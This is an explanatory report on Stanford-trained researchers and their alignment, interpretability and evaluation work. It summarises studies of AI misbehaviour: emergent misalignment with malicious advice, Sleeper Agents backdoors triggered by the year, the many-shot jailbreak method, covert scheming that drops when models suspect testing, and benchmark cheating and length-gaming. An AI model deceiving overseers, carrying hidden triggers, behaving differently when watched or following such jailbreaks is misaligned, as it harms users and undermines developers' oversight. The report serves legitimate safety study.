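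Outside the lab, she also co-wrote a prominent alignment paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in 2026. She and her co-authors trained models on one narrow task, writing computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Their answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The rate of such answers reached 50% in some cases, and the effect appeared in models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Developers who adjust a model for one purpose may therefore need to test its behaviour far more widely.

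### Jesse Mu and hidden behaviour

Mu took a shorter route to Anthropic than Bowman did. He received his Stanford doctorate in computer science in 2023, under Goodman, after degrees at Boston College and Cambridge. During the doctorate he spent time at MIT and at the research labs of Facebook and DeepMind. He studied how language can be used as a tool for machine learning, such as by training a model on written explanations as well as correct answers, or by building agents that cooperate by talking to each other.

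The evidence for his team is the Stanford NLP Group's September 2025 entry. Stanford CoCoLab still listed him at Anthropic in May 2026 but didn't name a team.

Mu was third author and Bowman a later author of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ordinary safety training can remove a hidden bad behaviour. The team first created such a behaviour by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert a weakness that an attacker could use when it gave the year as 2024.

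The researchers then tried the usual remedies of training the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that produced bad behaviour and training against them. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. In some cases, training against those prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

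The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once it exists. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment did not show that it would arise on its own. For this reason, critics saw the study as mostly about deliberate tampering. Supporters answered that a developer who can't remove a planted fault should not assume that training would remove a natural one.

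Mu also co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil and colleagues, 2024), whose second author was Esin Durmus, the former Stanford postdoc. The paper describes an attack that uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and then asks a real one. A few examples usually have little effect, but with as many as 256 the model often follows the pattern. The effect grew smoothly and predictably with the number of examples. Training the model to refuse only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

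These papers are clearly safety research, but members of Anthropic's alignment team can also help shape the product. Anthropic says the team's work includes developing training methods and data to make Claude helpful as well as harmless and honest, and designing its personality as an assistant. Even the narrow definition of a safety role therefore includes some work that makes Claude a better product.

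### Yining Chen and weak-to-strong generalization

Chen's doctoral research was unusually close to the alignment problem that Chen later worked on. Chen (2023) studied how a model trained on one kind of data can work well on another, in the thesis *Principled algorithms for domain adaptation and generalization*. Ma supervised the thesis, and Ermon and Hashimoto also advised it. Chen's *CV* lists two earlier papers with Ma on self-training, in which a model labels new data and learns from those imperfect labels. Ananya Kumar, who also later went to OpenAI, co-wrote one of them.

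The Org's page *Yining Chen* lists the same degrees, from Dartmouth and Stanford, so it very likely describes the same person. It dates Chen's job at OpenAI to July 2023. Five months later, Chen and 11 co-authors released a paper on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began from the worry that people will be unable to judge the work of such models reliably. Since no such model existed, they replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the very capable system with a larger one. The experiment had four steps:

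1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The authors then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the large model's best performance the imperfect labels had closed:

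share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A large model that scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of that gap. One that copied the small model's mistakes would recover none.

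When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The researchers then changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident and the weaker model's label disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, a page for a talk by the company's Superalignment team, this brought performance close to GPT-3.5's. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is a serious weakness because preference training depends on such judgments.

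OpenAI also released code and announced a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman models. Stanford researchers were among those who took up the theory. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that under certain assumptions the strong model's gain depends on how much it disagrees with its teacher:

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement between the two

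All three quantities are average squared differences. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the strong model's answers differ from the weak labels by 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. The strong model has a lower error because some of the weak model's mistakes don't fit any pattern it can represent, so it cannot reproduce them. The result assumes that the strong model's possible answers include the truth and form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also possible. Large neural networks may not satisfy this when developers retrain all of their layers.

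In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues found the effect in simple models with no pretraining, where it came only from the student's larger size. They also proved limits on how far the student can surpass its teacher. The effect is therefore not unique to models such as GPT-4, but it doesn't guarantee that a sufficiently capable model will work out what its supervisors meant.

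The hardest question is whether a small model is a good substitute for a person. A small model's mistakes may look like noise to a large one, which can then ignore them. But a large model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and could learn to give the answer that a person would wrongly approve of. The paper acknowledges this difference, but its results can't show how much it matters.

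Chen's part in this work is good evidence of an alignment job in 2023, but not of one today. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, and The Org lists Chen only as "Member of Technical Staff". Chen was not the first author, so the paper does not place Chen under the middle definition of a safety role.

### Manas Joglekar and deliberative alignment

Joglekar, another of the paper's authors, also has a doctorate from Stanford. The *BibTeX records* at dblp, a database of computer science publications, list his 2016 thesis, *Reliable data quality assessment*, and the weak-to-strong paper under the same author record. According to me.sh, a site that compiles professional profiles, he also worked at Google and was a founding engineer at Snorkel AI.

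He wrote several papers with Ré, but more with the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Aditya Parameswaran. He is left out of the count for lack of evidence that Ré advised his doctorate. Some of his early research was on estimating the accuracy of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and of other sources that may be wrong. That research is relevant to his later work on weak-to-strong generalization, which is also about learning from an unreliable source.

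Joglekar was later second author of Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberative Alignment*, which OpenAI first released in December 2024. Safety training had usually shown models examples of good and bad answers and left them to infer the rules. The new method taught them the text of the rules and trained them to reason about it before answering. OpenAI used it on its "o" series of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. The training had these steps:

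1. Staff start with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant safety rules, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and staff keep only the good ones.
4. Staff remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains. It has to learn the rules, because it can no longer read them.
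5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules. It does not see the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from the scoring model in the last step is a safety measure. If the scoring model rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model under training might learn to write acceptable reasons while acting on others, and people could then learn little from reading them. The method also needed no human-written answers, so it was cheaper to extend than one that relied on staff to label every case.

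OpenAI reported that the method made models better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. These goals often conflict, because the easiest way to avoid helping with harmful requests is to refuse anything that sounds suspicious. The models also did better on kinds of requests absent from their safety training, such as those in other languages or in coded text.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried the method on a more difficult problem, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reported on models that had learned a short set of rules against deception. The researchers counted covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or secretly breaking a rule, in 26 evaluations. The rate of these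 actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

Part of that fall may have come from the models recognising the tests. After training, they mentioned more often in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. When the researchers varied how strongly the models believed this, the models took covert actions less often when they thought they were being tested. The improvement in real use could therefore be smaller than the measured one. Some serious failures also remained, and even a rate of 0.4% could mean many incidents in a model with millions of users.

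### Jacob Steinhardt's career outside the labs

Steinhardt took up AI safety earlier than the others and has mostly worked on it outside the labs. In 2016, two years before he finished his doctorate under Liang, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) with researchers from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. Much writing on AI risk at the time was about hypothetical superintelligent machines. The authors instead described five problems that researchers could study in existing systems, often with a cleaning robot as their example:

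- The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes.
- Its owner can't inspect every corner after every job, so it must learn from occasional checks. The authors called this scalable oversight, the same problem that Bowman's team studied six years later.
- While trying out new ways to clean, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
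- Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

After his doctorate, Steinhardt worked at OpenAI and then became a professor at Berkeley. His group there helped create MMLU, the test that Bowman used in the oversight experiment. In 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds public tools for examining AI systems. One tool describes what individual parts of a network respond to, and another searches long records of an agent's actions for unexpected behaviour. The founders argue that outsiders need such tools because the public should not have to rely on a company's own account of its models.

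Steinhardt is counted with the graduates at universities, not with those in safety roles at frontier labs. The lab count also leaves out any other graduate who studies AI safety as a professor or at a non-profit, so a low count could partly reflect a preference for working on the subject elsewhere.

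## Did the interpretability doctorates join lab interpretability teams?

One of the interpretability graduates, Zhengxuan Wu, clearly works on interpretability at a frontier lab. He finished his Stanford doctorate in 2026 and went to Google DeepMind. Atticus Geiger, who finished in 2023, is at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. John Hewitt was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind before becoming a professor at Columbia University. Jing Huang, also known for interpretability research at Stanford, does not appear to have graduated yet.

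All four have studied how to interpret a network's internal activity. Geiger and Wu are best known for causal abstraction, which they developed with the Stanford professors Thomas Icard, Potts and Goodman. It addresses a problem that Hewitt's earlier method, probing, does not solve.

### From probing to causal abstraction

A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find out what the numbers contain, a researcher can train a much simpler model, a probe, to read something off them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for grammar this way. In "The dog near the trees barks", the word "barks" stands next to "trees" but belongs with "dog". If a linguist draws the sentence as a tree, "dog" is one step from "barks" and "trees" is two steps away. Hewitt and Manning searched for a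 single matrix B that would turn activations into these distances:

steps between two words ≈ ‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖²

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two words. The same matrix worked well across many sentences, so the activations must have encoded much of the tree.

In the talk *Understanding Language Models through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) presented structural probing as a step towards fixing models when they fail. But a probe only shows that information is present in a model, and the model might never use it.

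Causal abstraction tests use directly, by changing the activations and watching the output. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. This belief is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, the partial sum. An interchange intervention tests it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. It answers 15. Save the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum, which should be 9.
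3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the new answer with the causal model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 supports the explanation. If the network still answers 6, the copied activations probably did not matter. If it answers 15, they contained the whole result rather than the partial sum.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

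accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer ÷ all swaps tried

At 100%, the network behaves exactly like the causal model on every swap tested. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory, in which an explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies what the network does. The theory also covers other interpretability methods, including steering, where researchers alter activations to push a model's output in a chosen direction.

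An explanation that scores 80% for accuracy could be perfect for four-fifths of inputs and wrong for the rest, or mediocre everywhere. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) introduced a way to sort inputs by how they behave under swaps, which identifies the groups for which an explanation is nearly perfect. The researcher still has to propose the explanation first.

### Distributed alignment search and the Alpaca study

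The addition example works only if someone knows which activations to copy. In practice, a network may spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. Geiger, Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman developed distributed alignment search to address this by looking for the variable along new axes.

Suppose two neurons have values (3, 1) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run, and the variable is stored in their sum. Swapping either neuron alone would also change the difference between them. So the researcher describes each state by its sum and difference, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling. The base becomes (4, 2) and the source becomes (6, −4). Taking the sum from the source and the difference from the base gives (6, 2), which converts back to neuron values of (4, 2).

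Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The method therefore learns a rotation R by gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks. The network's own weights stay fixed. Each step does a swap and adjusts R so that the network's output moves closer to the causal model's prediction. If the first k rotated coordinates hold the variable, the new activation is:

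new state = Rᵀ × [first k coordinates of R × source, remaining coordinates of R × base]

Researchers then check the accuracy on pairs of inputs that they didn't use to learn R.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. This version also learned how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca's task was to say yes if an amount lay between two prices, and no otherwise. One possible explanation of how it did this was that it checked the amount against each price and said yes if the amount passed both checks.

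| Run | Price range | Amount | At or above lower price? | At or below upper price? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $2 to $5 | $1.50 | No | Yes | No |
| Source | $3 to $6 | $7.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Base, with the source's first check | $2 to $5 | $1.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swap in the last row is a demanding test because the network outputs "no" for both original inputs, so copying the source's answer would give another "no". The network should output "yes" only if the copied activations hold the result of the first check and the rest of the network combines that result with the second check's.

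The team compared four explanations. The two that checked the amount against the price boundaries matched Alpaca's behaviour well. The other two fitted less well. In one, the model measured the amount's distance from the middle of the range, and in the other it carried the whole range forward as a unit. The match held when the researchers changed the prices and added irrelevant text to the instructions. This was good evidence about a single easy task, in a model much smaller than those at the frontier labs.

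Critics have questioned whether learning the rotation makes success too easy. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a swap can change the output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The researcher would then mistake a way to control the network for the network's own method. Wu, Geiger and others replied that the critics' definition of this kind of illusion would also rule out explanations that everyone accepts, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics had trained and tested the method.

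*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raised a more general objection. It proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any transformation instead of only a rotation. In one experiment, they reached 100% accuracy with a randomly initialised language model that couldn't do the task. The proof does not overturn the Alpaca result, since a rotation is far more restricted. But it means that high accuracy is informative only if the allowed transformations are limited, and those limits rest on an assumption about how networks store information.

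### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's interpretability team used sparse autoencoders, which produce their own list of candidate variables, whereas distributed alignment search starts with a variable that a person has proposed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. Anthropic's researchers first broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 they extracted millions of features, including some related to deception and flattery, from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

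If such features are accurate, developers could use them to detect an idea inside a model or to steer the model by strengthening that idea. Wu and his fellow doctoral student Arora led a test of whether the features work better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025), which they wrote with Geiger, Huang, Jurafsky, Manning and others, compared about a dozen methods on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

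The authors chose 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features and had a language model write passages with and without each one. In the detection test, a method had to tell the two kinds of passage apart from the activations. In the steering test, it had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it dealt with the request and whether it was fluent. The authors combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

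steering score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so a model that wrote at length about the Golden Gate Bridge without answering the question scored zero.

The approximate averages for four of the methods were:

| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5, perfect = 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
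| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, the authors' own method | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept, or asking a model whether a passage contains it. Difference in means averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both of these simple methods on both tests, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels.

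The comparison somewhat favoured difference in means and ReFT-r1, which learned from labelled examples of each concept. The sparse autoencoders learned their features without such examples, and an automatic system labelled the features afterwards. Using the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised the autoencoders' detection score to about 0.92, so many of the features were probably better than their automatic labels suggested. Steering didn't improve, so poor labels can explain the detection result better than the steering result.

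### Later work on steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) responded to this kind of result in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguished features that respond when a model reads about an idea from features that make it write about that idea, and found that few features do both well. Picking the second kind made steering two to three times as effective, which brought sparse autoencoders close to methods that learn from labelled examples, though prompting remains an easy alternative.

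In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders after they had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Wu continued to work on steering. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), he and colleagues trained a steering method on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tested it on models of up to 27 billion parameters. The method greatly narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. It was also better than prompting at making a model avoid a concept when users tried to persuade it to stop doing so, which is closer to what a safety team needs.

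Geiger and Goodman have since been senior authors on *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which shows one way steering can go wrong. Steering usually moves activations in a straight line. The researchers asked a model with 8 billion parameters questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that its activations for the seven possible answers lay in order around a loop. When they moved an activation along the loop, the model's answer shifted smoothly from one day to the next. Moving it in a straight line cut across the middle of the loop, and the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

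Distances along such curves also matched differences in the model's answers much better than straight-line distances did. For months of the year, the correlation was 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line; for people's ages, it was 0.999 and 0.36. But the team chose concepts with a known order and fitted each curve using the correct answers. It is much less clear what curve, if any, a concept such as honesty would follow.

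Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which Geiger co-wrote, applies this idea to sparse autoencoders. It describes a curve along which a model had arranged words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split the curve into 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and statistical correlation, none of them about rhyme. The paper still presents sparse autoencoders as valuable for finding features at scale without supervision. Goodfire is promoting its own methods here, so independent tests on concepts that matter for safety would be more persuasive.

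### Where Geiger, Wu, Hewitt and Huang went

| Person | Stanford doctorate | After the doctorate | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atticus Geiger | 2023 | Non-profit research group | Goodfire, a start-up |
| Zhengxuan Wu | 2026 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, working on interpretability |
| John Hewitt | 2024 | Visiting researcher, Google DeepMind | Assistant professor, Columbia University |
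| Jing Huang | Not known to be finished | Does not apply | Stanford |

Geiger took his doctorate in linguistics, with Potts as his main adviser and Icard as co-chair. According to his CV, he started a remote, non-profit interpretability group in October 2023 with a grant from Open Philanthropy, two months before he finished his doctorate. He now seems to work at Goodfire, although a January 2026 copy of his homepage still listed only the non-profit group. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* lists him as one of its own lecturers in autumn 2025, and Stanford's *Course description* for a spring 2026 interpretability class lists him under Goodfire. He also co-wrote *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues), which Goodfire published in May 2026.

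The Stanford NLP Group still listed Geiger at the non-profit group, which put him among the 30 graduates at universities and research institutes. Counting him at Goodfire instead lowers that number to 29 and raises the number at start-ups, other companies and investment firms from 39 to 40. The number at frontier labs stays at 17.

Before turning to interpretability, Wu earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering, according to his CV, and he says he spent a few years learning about "space combustion and cloud computing". Google DeepMind appears to be his first employer since the doctorate. He says he works on interpretability there but doesn't name a team. Because he states the type of work himself, he meets the narrow definition of a safety role, as do Bowman and Mu.

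Some of his research bears directly on safety. He and Huang wrote *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) with other researchers, according to ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers. The paper reports that a model's internal signal that a request is harmful differs from its signal that it should refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened only the refusal signal, so the harmfulness signal remained even when the model complied. A developer could monitor that signal to detect harmful requests.

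According to his Stanford page, Hewitt finished in August 2024, started at Google DeepMind the same month and was due to start at Columbia in autumn 2025. He doesn't name his team at Google DeepMind. While there, he and his colleagues Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a paper that people need new words for the concepts models use. That is interpretability research, so he may well have worked alongside an interpretability team, but his long-term job is at a university. He describes his Columbia group as small and focused on interpretability and safety, among other subjects.

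Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a broad technical definition of "mechanistic" interpretability, which covers any description of a model's internals, and a narrow one, which covers only work on causal mechanisms. Hewitt's best-known work, on probing, belongs with Geiger's only under the broad definition, though a lab could hire for either kind of work.

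Huang was listed as a current student on the NLP Group's September 2025 roster and taught the spring 2026 class as a Stanford instructor. The roster also lists a different Jing Huang, a former visitor who is a manager at Amazon's Alexa AI. Huang, the doctoral student, created RAVEL with Wu, Geiger and others. This 2024 benchmark tests whether a method can change one fact stored in a model about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

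All three who have finished still work on interpretability, one at a frontier lab, one at a start-up and one at a university. Only the one at the frontier lab counts towards the labs' share. More people may soon follow them into the field, since Stanford received over 200 applications for the class it was offering for the first time in spring 2026.

Other graduates of these groups have worked on interpretability without making it their main subject. Alex Tamkin, at Anthropic, is the first author of *Codebook Features*, which ML Anthology lists among Goodman's 2024 papers. It describes a way to build a network's activations from a fixed set of codes so that people can read them more easily. Tamkin also co-wrote Anthropic's sparse autoencoder papers in 2023 and 2024. Esin Durmus of the Societal Impacts team co-wrote the 2024 paper too, so authorship doesn't show that either of them belonged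 to the interpretability team.

### Tom Henighan and other Stanford departments

At least one member of Anthropic's interpretability team earned a Stanford doctorate outside the groups studied here. Tom Henighan earned his in physics in 2016 under David Reis, using the Linac Coherent Light Source, a powerful X-ray laser, to measure how atoms move in solids. He later worked as a machine learning engineer at Beehive AI, and then at OpenAI, where he studied scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. A November 2025 copy of his website describes him as one of Anthropic's first employees and a member of its interpretability team.

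He was the last-named author of the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, and helped build the kind of tool that Wu and Arora tested in AxBench. He is also an author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. Michael Sklar is another author of that paper, and the same name appears with Wu, Potts and Geiger on a Stanford steering paper. The match suggests another link between Stanford and the team, but it doesn't show where Sklar studied or who advised him.

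Henighan had some contact with Stanford's language and machine learning teaching. His website includes projects for three of the university's courses, and the staff of the natural language processing course singled out his poster about a model that answers questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. By then he had finished his physics dissertation, which was about vibrating crystals. A count of all Stanford doctorates at Anthropic would therefore include him, but a count by doctoral adviser would not credit him to the NLP Group.

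## What became of the people who built Stanford's evaluations?

Stanford groups built two widely used evaluations of language models, HELM and AlpacaEval. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of HELM, stayed at the university. Yann Dubois, who worked on AlpacaEval, went into post-training at OpenAI. Esin Durmus, a former postdoc who helped with HELM, is at Anthropic, studying how AI affects people. Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, also former postdocs who helped with HELM, went to OpenAI, but their teams there are unclear. There is no public evidence that any of the five tests models for dangerous capabilities, the kind of evaluation that can delay a release.

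### HELM

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. As of 2022, each developer picked its own. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, counted 405 datasets in the major papers on language models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had none in common. Even when two developers used the same dataset, one might train its model on similar questions while the other only put a few examples in the prompt. Details of the prompt alone could move a model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

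HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests, using the same simple prompts. It organised the tests as a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario is a task on one kind of text in one language, such as answering questions about English news articles. The seven metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (whether it copes with changes such as typing errors), fairness (whether it copes with a change of dialect, for example), bias, toxicity and efficiency.

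The team measured 98 (87.5%) of the 112 possible combinations of the 16 core scenarios and seven metrics. Another 26 scenarios covered particular skills and risks, including reasoning, repeating copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

Before HELM, published results for the average model covered 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, or fewer than three. HELM raised that to 96.0%, or more than 15, and technical problems with a few models prevented full coverage. The earlier figure shows how hard it was to compare one model with another, though developers could still have tested their models thoroughly on tasks outside the 16 that HELM chose.

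The extra metrics revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have missed. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the team made small changes to the text. Meta's OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting Twitter posts, but it did much worse on posts in African American English than on posts in White English.

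The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. Fees for the commercial models came to $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 GPU hours. The team published every prompt and answer.

HELM later grew into a general software framework. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for medicine, images and audio, among others. New leaderboards were still appearing in late 2025. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compared models in Arabic and found that older Arabic-specific models did worse than general multilingual ones.

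Active development of HELM ended on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time and will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. HELM remains a free tool that researchers can run on models of their choice, although some tests may stop working as companies change or withdraw models. It is also an archive of past results, but its leaderboards will become less useful as a guide to the newest models.

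Publishing the tests also made them easier to cheat on. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers deliberately trained "cheating" models on the test questions from HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to do the task. Liang and his co-authors had listed this problem as a caveat in 2022, and said they knew little about how many of the 30 models it affected.

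### AlpacaEval and the advantage of long answers

HELM works best when there is a correct answer to compare with. A chatbot asked to write a polite email declining an invitation could give many good answers. Paying people to judge them is slow and expensive, so AlpacaEval uses a language model instead.

The test has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Stanford's Alpaca. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

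The judge tended to prefer longer answers. The developers first left this alone because people had a similar bias, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could climb it by being wordy. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. They fitted this equation to the judge's decisions:

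chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50% and negative numbers less. The model term stands for how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

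length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

Here φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. To get the corrected score, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the average chance of winning.

Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, but writes long answers that add 1.0. Leaving aside the instruction term, the total is 0.6, which gives a win rate of about 65%. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the win rate drops to about 40%.

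Dubois and his co-authors checked the correction by asking the same models to be either concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Original win rate, concise | Original win rate, detailed | Corrected win rate, concise | Corrected win rate, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

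The correction removed almost all of the advantage Mixtral got from writing more, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points, down from 15. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. After the correction for answer length, the correlation between its ranking and AlpacaEval's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 means the same order. The increase had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the correction improved the ranking is fairly good but not conclusive. Some models moved a long way, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that rose 20 places. Its answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's.

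A developer might also exploit the correction by cutting an answer short whenever the model was doing badly. The equation could then attribute the poor results to length and raise the score. To prevent this, the researchers limited how much of a model's performance the length term could explain.

AlpacaEval closely predicts which models people vote for, with a correlation of 0.98. Its developers acknowledge that voters may be swayed by style and may not notice a factual mistake. AlpacaEval measures how much people like a model's answers, so a dangerous model could do very well on it.

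### Jobs after HELM and AlpacaEval

| Person | Tie to Stanford | Latest known job | Strictest definition of a safety role met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | Doctorate, 2025 | Senior Research Scholar, Stanford HAI | Not at a lab |
| Yann Dubois | Former doctoral student | Co-lead of a post-training team, OpenAI | None |
| Alex Tamkin | Doctorate | Researcher, Anthropic | Middle |
| Esin Durmus | Postdoc, 2020 to 2022 | Societal Impacts team, Anthropic | Middle |
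| Shibani Santurkar | Postdoc | OpenAI | Team unknown |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Postdoc | OpenAI | Team unknown |
| Deep Ganguli | Staff, HAI | Head of Societal Impacts, Anthropic | Middle |

Only Bommasani and Tamkin are in the main count of doctoral graduates. Tamkin and Ganguli are in the table because of their evaluation work at Anthropic, and neither co-wrote HELM or the length-controlled AlpacaEval paper. The Surya Ganguli on HELM's author list is a different person.

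The source for Bommasani's job is the April 2026 copy of Jurafsky's list at Stanford University. He has described his subject as the societal impact of AI, especially foundation models. He could probably have done similar research at a lab, but he would have been studying his own employer.

Dubois's Stanford papers might suggest that he evaluates models at OpenAI, but his main work there is post-training. In a podcast interview from May 2026, which The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* reproduces in edited form, the host introduces him as co-lead of the Post-training Frontiers team, and Dubois describes three parts to its work:

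- It decides which improvements from OpenAI's specialist teams go into the final training run.
- It carries out that run, on a very large number of processors.
- It works on general abilities such as following instructions, using software functions, remembering, and deciding how long to think about a question.

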